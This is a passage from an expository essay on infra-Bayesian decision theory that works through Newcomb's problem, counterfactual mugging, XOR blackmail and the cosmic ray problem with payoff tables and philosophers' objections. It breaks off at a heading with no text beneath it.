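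If the predictor is in fact right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing would earn 9, much more than tossing the coin. The infra-Bayesian rule recommends the coin for any accuracy interval that has 0.55 strictly inside it. It recommends always one-boxing only if the hypothesis already puts the accuracy above 0.55.

### Evidential decision theory in disguise

A reader of the 2022 distillation objected that its infra-Bayesian agent looked like an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to worlds in which the predictor is wrong. The reader argued that the Nirvana trick only disguises a distribution over worlds. The distillation's author agreed that the agent behaves exactly like an evidential one in Newcomb's problem, but said it behaves differently in other problems, such as counterfactual mugging.

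Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents assign the same values in Newcomb's problem but calculate them differently. To evaluate one-boxing, an evidential agent discards the outcomes in which it two-boxes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If it is certain that the predictor is right, only the $1 million outcome is left. The infra-Bayesian agent deletes the contradicted branches without rescaling, lets Murphy choose among the rest, and also gets $1 million. With a fallible predictor of accuracy a, the values 10a and 11 − 10a are also the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing, so an evidential agent would switch at a = 0.55 as well.

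Aryal and colleagues accept that an evidential agent one-boxes, but they say that it misrepresents the causal structure of the problem, while their own agent one-boxes "for the correct reason". Their experiment doesn't support this contrast, because their agent calculates expected reward directly from a policy, without representing any causal structure. Evidence that infra-Bayesian agents have a better reason for one-boxing would have to come from problems where the two theories recommend different choices.

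Newcomb's problem can't supply that evidence, because the agent observes nothing before it acts, so its policy is just its act. The best policy is therefore also the act with the best expected result. The theories can recommend different choices once the agent observes something first. An evidential agent conditions on the observation and drops the branches that the observation rules out, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value of those branches in its offset.

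Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a variation where the agent sees inside the opaque box before choosing, unless it pays a fee not to look. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, whatever it sees, and treats this as evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, it will pay up to $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 to avoid looking. An agent that chose between whole plans would avoid this absurd fee, because it could look and take one box anyway. Wells calls that plan insane and thinks nobody would defend it, since the agent may have to take a box it can see is empty and leave $1,000 behind.

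An infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to its own policies, so it can always compare them. It therefore avoids the formal difficulty that evidential decision theory has when an agent is certain of its own choice. This improves the formulation of Newcomb's problem but does not change the answer.

### The two-boxer's objection

Causal decision theorists have a more basic complaint. The dominance argument compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 when the box is full, and $1,000 with nothing when it is empty. Gelb's table treats the $1,001,000 outcome and the empty-handed outcome as contradictions, so each column contains only one sum of money and neither comparison can be made. Gelb doesn't assign a loss to $1,001,000, because it never occurs in the model. A two-boxer can fairly say that the model supports one-boxing by excluding the outcomes the dominance argument relies on.

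The obvious reply is that a perfect predictor makes those outcomes impossible anyway. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, explains why this does not move a causalist. In his formulation, an agent evaluates an act in two steps. For each way the world might be, it asks what the act would bring about there, and then it averages the answers by its credence in each possibility. Suppose the agent is certain that the prediction is accurate and has credence c that it will one-box. It then has credence c that the box is full, and the causal values are

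- one-boxing: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $0,
- two-boxing: c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000.

Two-boxing is still $1,000 better for every c. The agent is certain that it will not get $1,001,000, but it would get that sum if the box were full and it took both. A causalist needs the model to include this zero-probability outcome in order to say what taking both boxes would do.

In Gallow's simplest example, an agent must choose between a left box and a right box with identical contents. Each box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to choose the left one, and $10 if it expected the agent to choose the right one. The agent is certain that the prediction is accurate. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 for the left box. An infra-Bayesian agent with the contradiction rule would too, since it values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10. An onlooker who can see into the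 boxes would consider the payment a waste, because the right box holds the same amount and is free. Causalists conclude that an agent who wants to pay is confusing control over its beliefs with control over what is in the boxes.

The infra-Bayesian answer does not depend on deleting outcomes, however. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, each hard-coded environment includes that error rate, and the model again contains the disputed outcome, with a two-boxer having a 10 per cent chance of $1,001,000. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $900,000 against $101,000. The causalist should instead reject the assumption, made in both versions, that the chance of a full box varies with the policy under consideration. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential theory, argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor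 is infallible, and that people who think so are under a cognitive illusion. If he is right, an infra-Bayesian gains nothing by insisting that the predictor is perfect.

Refuting the dominance argument would not settle whether to take both boxes either. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle is false. They still defend taking both boxes, but their argument relies on a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

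One-boxers usually argue that they end up richer. Wells replies that the expected-return version of this argument begs the question, because the expected return of an act is the same thing as its evidential value. The objection applies equally to Gelb's definition of the optimal policy as the one with the lowest expected loss under its own distribution. Wells also denies that the wealth of one-boxers shows they are rational. He imagines an observer who puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box gets rich, but would have been $1,000 richer by taking both. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in the same position. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, for instance, they are rich because they have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

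An infra-Bayesian can partly answer this. Eye colour does not depend on the agent's policy, so in the blue-eyes case ν gives the same contents for every policy, and a blue-eyed agent that knows its eye colour takes both boxes. The theory therefore does not favour a habit just because it correlates with wealth. The brain scan is harder because two descriptions of it fit a predictor with an excellent record. If an agent with a different policy would have had a different scan, ν should depend on the policy and the agent should one-box. If the neural property usually accompanies one-boxing but the agent would have had it anyway, ν should not depend on the policy and the agent should two-box. Infra-Bayesian theory takes ν as an input, so the modeller has to decide which description is correct before calculating.

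The best answer to the two-boxer is that even causalists agree an agent should bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction if it can. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, writes on his blog that nobody disputes this. The infra-Bayesian rule evaluates policies from the standpoint before the prediction, so someone designing an agent that would later meet the predictor would have a causal reason to build in the infra-Bayesian choice.

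Schwarz would not accept that this makes one-boxing rational for an agent that is still free to choose. On his account, binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan rather than making a decision. He also argues that a friend who had looked into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever they saw, so the agent already knows what better-informed advice would be. An infra-Bayesian can reply that if the agent has a policy of taking such advice, the friend will nearly always see an empty box. This correctly explains why the policy is bad, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad once the friend has looked.

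The mathematics does not settle the dispute, because a causalist can use infra-Bayesian methods too. The causalist's hypothesis would contain two ordinary environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and no rule about contradictions. In the worst case, one-boxing then yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. Gelb's hypothesis and the causalist's are both legitimate inputs to the same decision rule. A one-shot problem gives the agent no evidence for choosing between them, which is one reason Kosoy emphasizes repeated play so heavily.

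## Counterfactual mugging

Unlike Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging distinguishes infra-Bayesian agents from evidential ones, because the agent learns how a fair coin landed before it acts.

In Gelb's version, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules and trusts the predictor. The coin has landed heads.

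### Why causal and evidential agents refuse

A causal agent compares the effects of paying and refusing. The coin has already been tossed, so nothing the agent does now can earn the $10,000. Paying would only lose the agent $100, so it refuses.

An evidential agent also refuses, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is evidence that the box is full. Paying the mugger is evidence only that the predictor would have handed over $10,000 if the coin had landed tails. The agent has already conditioned on heads, so it assigns zero probability to receiving that money. Its expected return is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses.

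Both agents would have wanted something different before the toss. If a causal agent could commit to paying before the predictor had made any prediction, it would give up to $4,950 for the chance. In her interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy complained that the classical theories have no mechanism of their own for keeping to such a plan and need an "external crutch" to handle these cases.

### The calculation before the toss

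The agent has two policies, to pay on heads or to refuse. Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, their expected returns are

- pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,
- refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

Paying is therefore the updateless answer by a wide margin. In the version Kosoy described to Filan, the prize is $1 million and a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average.

Paying can be better even if the predictor is far from perfect. If the predictor is right with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars, because the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

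Gelb converts the dollar amounts into losses between 0 and 1. Receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, losing $100 is a loss of 1, and ending with nothing is a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. Murphy chooses the prediction, and an action that contradicts the prediction deletes the branch in which the action happens.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts paying | Murphy predicts refusing | Largest expected loss |
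|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | heads branch deleted; 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | heads branch deleted; 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The worst case for each policy is a correct prediction, so the agent pays, with an expected loss of 0.5 against about 0.990.

However, Murphy only slightly prefers to predict a payer correctly. A contradiction counts as the best outcome, $10,000, so a mispredicted payer gets the equivalent of $5,000 on average (0.5), only $50 more than a correctly predicted one (0.495). A small bias toward tails reverses this preference. If the probability of heads is h, Murphy gains by mispredicting a payer when h is below 10,000/20,100, or about 0.4975. At h = 0.4, for example, paying is actually worth $5,960, but under the bounded rule its value is $4,000.

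This error in the value never changes the decision. When the prediction is wrong, paying is still worth 10,000h dollars and refusing is worth zero, so the agent pays however small h is. When heads is so likely that paying is a bad policy, Murphy predicts correctly and the agent refuses. Bounded Nirvana therefore gives the updateless answer for every coin that has some chance of landing heads.

### What an update has to remember

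This assumes that the agent chooses its policy before the toss and then carries it out. Kosoy grants that an agent with an ordinary credal set can always do this. It is harder to describe an agent that learns the coin landed heads, revises its beliefs, reconsiders its options and still pays.

Kosoy told Filan that the obvious way to update a set of distributions, conditioning each one separately on the observation, is not dynamically consistent. After the observation, the agent may prefer a different action from the one it had planned for that case. She called counterfactual mugging "the perfect example". Choosing a plan for its worst case often means accepting a poor result in one branch to avoid a disaster in another, and an agent that forgets the other branches no longer sees any reason to accept the poor result.

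Conditioning each distribution separately also discards how well it predicted the observation. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of two distributions that assign the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The first probability is fifty times the second, but after conditioning and rescaling, the two distributions are treated equally.

An agent could keep this information by not rescaling, so that the distributions have total weights of 0.5 and 0.01. On its own, this makes the problem worse. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the second distribution can be worth at most 0.01, so Murphy will nearly always choose it, and the agent will plan around the distribution under which the observation was very unlikely.

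That distribution looks bad only because the agent has left out the branches where the observation did not occur, which hold most of the distribution's value. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.6 in those branches under either distribution. They contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first distribution and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 to the second. If the agent's next action has a utility of 0.4 under both, their full values are 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5 and 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.594 = 0.598. Murphy now chooses the first, which gave the observation a much higher probability.

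Infra-Bayesian theory therefore replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a weighted measure, an ordinary probability distribution μ multiplied by a number λ. The second part is the offset b, a number that is zero or more. If U is the agent's utility function, the value of the pair is

λ × (expected utility under μ) + b.

In Kosoy's explanation, the multiplier represents the initial probability that the agent would reach its present branch, and the constant represents the expected utility of the other branches. Diffractor and Vanessa call such a pair an affine measure, or a-measure, because its value is a linear function of utility plus a constant.

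When the agent observes h, it updates every pair in its set as follows:

1. It keeps the part of m that covers courses of events in which h occurs, and does not rescale it.
2. It works out the expected utility of the part it has removed and adds this to b.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set, using the same two numbers for every pair, so that the worst possible value from here on is 0 and the best is 1.

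In the last step, the agent treats all the pairs alike, so the step cannot change which action has the better worst case, although rescaling each pair by a different amount could.

This also explains why a Bayesian in an ordinary environment doesn't need offsets. With a single distribution, the other branches contribute the same constant to every action available now, so dropping it doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The offset matters if the constant differs between distributions or depends on what the agent does now.

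### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Diffractor and Vanessa show the effect of different constants with an example that has no predictor. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in.

- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 if it does not.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

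Before the toss, the agent can compare four policies.

| Say on heads | Say on tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. It gives up half of what the agent could have earned in COPY in exchange for a much better result in REVERSE HEADS.

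Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that conditions each environment separately finds that saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent. If it happens to say "heads", its overall worst case falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

An agent that keeps offsets isn't indifferent. It has settled on saying "tails" if the coin lands tails, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On seeing heads, it calculates

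- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.25 at worst,
- "tails": 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.5 at worst.

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. The tails branch can no longer yield any reward, but the agent still uses its value to work out which environment it most needs to guard against. COPY already looked good because of what would have happened on tails, so the agent chooses on heads to protect itself in REVERSE HEADS.

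The right word on heads also depends on what the agent would have said on tails. Suppose it would foolishly have said "heads" there. The offsets are then 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". Two agents with the same hypothesis and utilities that have seen the same coin result should therefore act differently because they would have acted differently if the coin had landed the other way.

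### The same rule applied to the mugging

In COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent's word on heads has no effect on what it would have received on tails. In the mugging it does. For an agent whose policy is to pay, the tails branch contributes 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. For an agent whose policy is to refuse, it contributes nothing. After seeing heads, the agent therefore calculates

- pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950,
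- refuse: 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0.

These are the values from before the toss, so the agent pays.

The update must let the offset, which records the value of the tails branch, vary with the action under consideration. If the agent treated the $5,000 from that branch as fixed, paying would be worth $4,950 and refusing $5,000, so it would refuse. Appel and Kosoy let the offset vary by updating the belief function, which assigns a set of pairs to each policy. To evaluate an action on heads, the agent combines it with its plan for tails, looks up the pairs for that complete policy and then updates them.

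The version with hard-coded predictions gives the same result. One environment contains the prediction that the agent pays and has an offset of $5,000 after heads, while the other contains the prediction that the agent refuses and has an offset of $0. Each offset is now fixed, but Murphy's choice of environment depends on the agent's policy, provided that contradicting a prediction counts as the best outcome. The following table shows the effects of the offset and the contradiction rule separately. A contradiction is worth $10,000, and the rows without offsets give values conditional on heads.

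| What the agent uses after seeing heads | Worst case if it pays | Worst case if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Contradiction rule only | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Offset only | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |
| Both | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

The agent pays only if it uses both the contradiction rule and the offset. With the contradiction rule alone, Murphy predicts correctly, but the agent has forgotten the branch in which a correct prediction would have benefited it. If the agent uses only the offset, it remembers that branch, but Murphy can put an agent that pays in the environment where the prediction was refusal, so it loses $100 on heads and gets nothing on tails.

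As in Newcomb's problem, the worst-case rule contributes little to the decision to pay. A Bayesian would also pay if it knew how the payments depended on its policy and used an offset calculated separately for each policy.

### Dynamic consistency and its price

Appel and Kosoy proved in 2020 that their update rule never makes an agent disagree with its earlier self. This holds for any policy, any observation h and any alternative plan for what to do after h. If the updated agent ranks the alternative above its current plan, it would also have ranked the policy with that alternative higher at the outset. The same is true if it ranks the alternative lower or ranks the two equally.

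The reason is a simple equation. Hold fixed what the agent does in every branch without h. For any plan after h,

value at the outset = c + P × (value after the update),

where c and P do not depend on the plan. The number c is the worst-case value the agent would have if everything after h were worth 0. P is the difference between c and the value it would have, on the most favourable plan, if everything after h were worth 1. As long as P is greater than zero, the two values rank all plans in the same order.

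In the COPY example, c is 0.25 and P is 0.5. After the final rescaling, saying "heads" is worth 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5. The equation gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for "heads" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "tails", the same worst-case values calculated earlier.

P replaces the probability of h in Bayes' theorem, and it equals that probability if the agent considers only one ordinary environment. Appel and Kosoy warn against reading P as a probability in general, and the mugging illustrates why. On a utility scale from 0 (losing $100) to 1 (gaining $10,000), c is about 0.005 and P is about 0.995 under the belief function without wrong predictions, although the coin is fair. P measures how much is at stake after the observation, and on heads nearly the whole scale is at stake because the agent's answer also determines what it would have received on tails. After rescaling, paying is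 worth about 0.498 and refusing about 0.005.

Appel and Kosoy also proved that an agent that updates on one observation and then on another gets the same result as if it had updated on both at once. Without this property, an agent's choices could depend on how it divided up its observations.

To be dynamically consistent, an infra-Bayesian agent needs more than a prior and an observation to update. It also needs its utility function, because it has to value the branches it removes, and its policy for those branches, because their value may depend on what it would have done there. Its updated beliefs can therefore depend on its preferences, whereas two Bayesians who share a prior and an observation will have the same beliefs afterwards, whatever each of them wants.

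In the mugging, this requirement is very easy to meet, since the agent has no decision to make on tails and only has to know what $10,000 would have been worth to it. For a long-lived agent, the requirement covers every situation it might have met but did not. Appel and Kosoy concede that real agents do not know their own policies so completely, and present the requirement as part of a theoretical ideal.

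The theorem also guarantees only agreement, not a good outcome. An agent that had settled on "heads" for the tails branch of the COPY example can secure at most 0.25, and no update will recover the 0.5 that a better plan would have secured.

### Whether it is rational to pay

People who disagree about counterfactual mugging agree on the arithmetic. Someone who refuses to pay can accept that paying was the better policy before the toss, and that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed tails. But it landed heads, and the refuser argues that missing a prize in an outcome that didn't happen is no reason to hand over $100 now.

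This objection is harder to answer than the two-boxer's, because one-boxers can point to their winnings. In the mugging, every agent that pays on heads ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses. Someone who thinks that rationality means winning still has to say whether to count the winnings of the agent facing the mugger or the average over both outcomes of the coin toss.

Defenders of paying often reply that the agent would have bound itself to pay if it had thought about the game in advance. But the agent did not bind itself, and it may never have heard of the game. Comparing the game with Newcomb's problem does not help the defenders. A one-boxer who acts as though it had bound itself expects to find a million dollars, so it is glad to have acted that way. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed heads, the agent would rather not be bound. If it acts as though it is free to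 refuse, it finds that it is, and it keeps its $100.

A better argument for paying is that someone building an artificial agent should build it to pay, since they don't know how future coins will land and others may copy the agent or inspect its source code. The refuser can reply that this applies only to builders, not to an agent already being asked for money. But anyone deciding how to make decisions is partly in the builder's position, because the conclusion will govern their future choices. A theory that makes an agent wish it could bind itself against its own later choices seems defective by the agent's own standards.

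Defending refusal on heads by causal and evidential agents' own standards is circular, because any decision theory looks best if an agent uses it to judge its choices at the moment of choice. A less biased test is to ask which way of deciding has the highest expected value from the agent's current position. By that test, paying is better in every future mugging.

The design argument is weaker if the coin has already landed. A builder who knew that it had landed heads would build an agent that refuses. With these payments, paying is the better policy only if the agent or its builder assigns heads a probability below about 0.990 when evaluating the policy. Someone who defends paying must therefore say when the policy should be evaluated and how much the agent may know at that point. The puzzle's description doesn't specify either, and this omission is a bigger problem if a mathematical fact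 replaces the coin.

Higher stakes also make consistency look less compelling. Suppose that on heads the predictor asks the agent to give up a hand, and on tails it saves the agent's life only if the agent would have given up the hand on heads. Nearly everyone would choose in advance to give up the hand. But a person facing the demand knows that their life was never in danger, and many people who would give up $100 for the sake of a consistent theory would not give up a hand. Their reluctance may just be weakness of will, so it doesn't refute the argument for paying, but it suggests that people are willing to pay in the original case partly because $100 is a small sum.

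Readers may be willing to refuse partly because they suspect fraud. In ordinary life, a stranger who asks for $100 and describes a prize that the listener has just missed is probably lying. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to the honest game and the rest to a fraud who always asks for $100 and never gives anything. The expected value of paying is then 4,950p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive if p is above about 0.02. An updateless agent can refuse real strangers because it assigns a lower probability than that to their being honest predictors. The puzzle stipulates that the agent trusts the predictor, but readers may still distrust it.

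An agent may also have a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about a branch that never happened. If the predictor makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation, the agent that sees heads may be the simulation, and the real coin may have landed tails. Paying would then cause the real agent to receive $10,000. An agent that gives this possibility probability s, and cares about the real agent's money as its own, should pay if 10,000s is more than 100(1 − s), which is true when s is above about 0.01. Even a causal agent can accept this reasoning. But it changes the problem, because it relies on the agent being unsure whether it is the simulation. It does not apply if the predictor studies the agent's character or source code without running a copy that has experiences like the agent's own.

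An agent might also take a position between paying and refusing on principle, by caring about the tails branch but less than about the branch it is in. Suppose it multiplies the offset by a number k between 0 and 1. With a prize of $10,000, it pays whenever k is above 0.01, so even a slight concern for the other branch is enough. With a prize of $101, it pays only if k is above about 0.99. Paying for the original $10,000 prize is therefore weak evidence that an agent is fully updateless. Unlike a fully updateless agent, one with k below 1 will sometimes depart from its earlier plan.

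### What the formalism adds and what it assumes

The agent that pays and the agent that refuses can have the same hypothesis, evidence and utility for money, and differ only in how they weight the policy-dependent offset. The agent that pays counts the offset in full, the agent that refuses drops it, and intermediate agents multiply it by k.

The update rule also removes a common objection to updateless agents, that they must ignore what they see. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees heads removes the tails outcomes from its measure and predicts the future from the heads outcomes alone. It also does not need the external crutch that Kosoy mentioned. It reconsiders its options after the toss and, by its own current evaluation, prefers to pay, so it is not the automaton that Schwarz describes in complaining about binding.

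None of this gives someone who refuses to pay a reason to start counting the offset. Diffractor and Vanessa added the offset because they required dynamic consistency, and the theorem confirms that they achieved it. Someone who thinks an agent may rightly abandon a plan once it knows how the coin landed rejects that requirement, and the theorem does not address their reasons.

The COPY example shows that worst-case agents need offsets even where nobody is predicting them, so an agent that dropped all its offsets to keep its $100 would also undermine its hedges in ordinary situations. But an agent can refuse the mugger without dropping them all. The agent in the third row of the table above refuses, yet it keeps its offsets and gives up only the contradiction rule. It still makes the right choice in the COPY example, where there are no predictions to contradict, so the example doesn't independently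 support paying the mugger.

That agent is also dynamically consistent. If its hypothesis contains both predictions and no rule about contradictions, its worst case before the toss is already −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it plans to refuse and keeps to the plan. Appel and Kosoy's theorem applies to it as well as to an agent that pays. Consistency over time therefore doesn't favour paying unless the agent's hypothesis already makes the prediction follow its policy. A causal theorist who thinks the prediction is fixed by the time the agent chooses will reject that assumption.

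## XOR blackmail and the cosmic ray problem

Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, which made one reader suspect that they are really the same. If so, infra-Bayesian agents should also make the mistakes that critics of evidential theory expose with two problems. In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent pays for good news about something its payment doesn't affect. In the cosmic ray problem, it makes a bad choice because it expects to make that choice.

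### The letter

An agent believes there is a 1 per cent chance that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1 million. A blackmailer, who is honest and predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the termites are there. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
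- There are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent knows how the scheme works. "XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".

| Agent's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter, costs $1,000 | No letter, costs $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, costs nothing | Letter, costs $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

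Termites are equally likely whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so paying only adds an average of $990 to its costs. But an evidential agent pays once it has received the letter, because paying then implies no termites and a $1,000 loss, while refusing implies termites and a $1 million loss. It would pay almost any sum below $1 million for the same reason.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version of the problem has higher stakes. An automated trader estimates a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher demands $100 million using the same scheme. A trader that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

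An evidential theorist could point out that among agents who receive the letter, those who pay end up far richer, but this comparison is misleading because an agent's policy determines when it gets a letter. Suppose 10,000 agents would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and about 100 houses in each group have termites. The 9,900 or so payers without termites receive letters and hand over $9.9 million in total. Among the refusers, only the 100 with termites receive letters, and they pay nothing.

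An evidential agent pays even if the blackmailer is an imperfect predictor. With 90 per cent accuracy, the chance of termites given a letter is about 8.3 per cent if the agent refuses and 0.1 per cent if it pays. The agent pays at any accuracy above about 51.3 per cent, although refusing is the cheaper policy at every accuracy.

### Defences of evidential theory

An older case against evidential theory is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent seems to have a reason not to smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Defenders reply that an agent who notices its craving already has this evidence, so smoking adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept this defence and recommend abandoning the smoking lesion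 as "badly confused". If everyone reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

They argue that the tickle defence fails in XOR blackmail, because once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, however well the agent knows its own motives. They also reject ratification, in which the agent reconsiders after learning what it was about to do. They think an evidential agent pays even if it knows it is going to pay.

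The argument against ratification assumes that the blackmailer predicts the agent's final action. If the blackmailer instead predicts the agent's decision, and the agent could still act against that decision, then an agent that learns it has decided to pay can infer that it has no termites. It would then do better to keep its $1,000. This change does not help the tickle defence, so XOR blackmail remains a problem for ordinary evidential decision theory.

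Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A causal agent reasons that paying cannot remove termites. Asked what would have happened had it paid, it describes a world in which it still gets the letter and still has termites, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. A functional agent reasons that its decision affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. Gelb's infra-Bayesian model resembles the functional account.

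### Gelb's calculation

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* sets the loss at 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing $1 million. The letter arrives with probability 0.99 if the predicted policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse. If no letter arrives, the agent has no decision to make, so it cannot contradict the prediction.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts paying | Murphy predicts refusing | Largest expected loss |
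|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | letter branch deleted; 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 ($10,990) |
| Refuse | letter branch deleted; 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 ($10,000) |

The agent refuses to pay because its worst-case expected loss is 0.01 if it refuses and 0.01099 if it pays. Murphy can mispredict either policy but gains nothing by it, because mispredicting a payer would reduce the expected loss to zero and mispredicting a refuser would leave it unchanged.

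A payer wrongly predicted to refuse has only a 1 per cent chance of contradicting the prediction. Such a small chance can be a problem for bounded Nirvana, but here the wrong prediction also benefits the agent. A blackmailer who expects a refusal sends no letter to a house without termites, so the payer keeps its $1,000. The result does not depend on Gelb's numbers, since a policy of paying always costs more than a policy of refusing, by the demand times the chance that there are no termites.

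An agent that decides only after the letter arrives also refuses to pay, provided it keeps the offset, which is the value of the branch in which no letter came. The table below assumes a correct prediction and shows what happens if the agent omits parts of the calculation.

| What the agent counts after the letter | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter branch, rescaled to probability 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
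| Letter branch, not rescaled | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |
| Letter branch, not rescaled, plus offset | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |

The top row is the evidential calculation. It wrongly omits the branch where no letter arrives, which is where an agent that pays has termites. Leaving out the rescaling reduces the apparent advantage of paying, but the calculation must include the offset to eliminate it.

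### Whether the worst case matters here

XOR blackmail can be solved without either the worst-case rule or the contradiction rule. Suppose the blackmailer's prediction can be wrong, so that an agent may pay and still have termites, at a cost of $1,001,000. If the blackmailer expects payment, paying costs $10,990 on average and refusing costs $10,000. If the blackmailer expects refusal, paying costs $10,010 on average and refusing still costs $10,000. Refusing is cheaper under either prediction, so an agent refuses whether it judges by the worst case, the best case or an average.

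The contradiction rule can do harm if the agent doesn't also plan for the worst case. An optimistic agent that counted contradictions as the best outcome would pay, hoping the blackmailer had mispredicted its choice.

An evidential agent would also refuse if it chose a whole policy before any letter could arrive, because its expected loss would be $10,990 with a policy of paying and $10,000 with a policy of refusing. Like counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail therefore distinguishes the infra-Bayesian agent from an evidential agent that decides after each observation, but not from one that chooses a whole policy. The cosmic ray problem can distinguish it from both, because an evidential agent observes nothing there before it acts, so planning ahead cannot help it.

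### The cosmic ray problem

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent and make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose an evidential agent is sure that it will take the $1 unless a ray hits it. Taking the $100 would then prove that a ray had hit it, and after the hospital bill the agent would be $900 worse off. It therefore takes the $1, and its belief is correct. An evidential agent that is sure it will take the $100 does take it, so its belief is also correct. Evidential theory gives an agent that starts with the first belief no way to reach the second.

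This happens only if the agent is extremely confident that it won't decide on the $100. If a cosmic ray hits the agent in one of every million decisions, it takes the $1 only if it thinks the chance of deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. Defenders of evidential theory can call such confidence unrealistic, but an agent that can inspect its own program might have it, and the theory doesn't identify anything wrong with the agent's belief.

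Causal and functional agents take the $100. If someone tells them that they only ever do so when a cosmic ray has hit them, they treat this pattern as a coincidence and break it by taking the $100 anyway.

### Appel's solution

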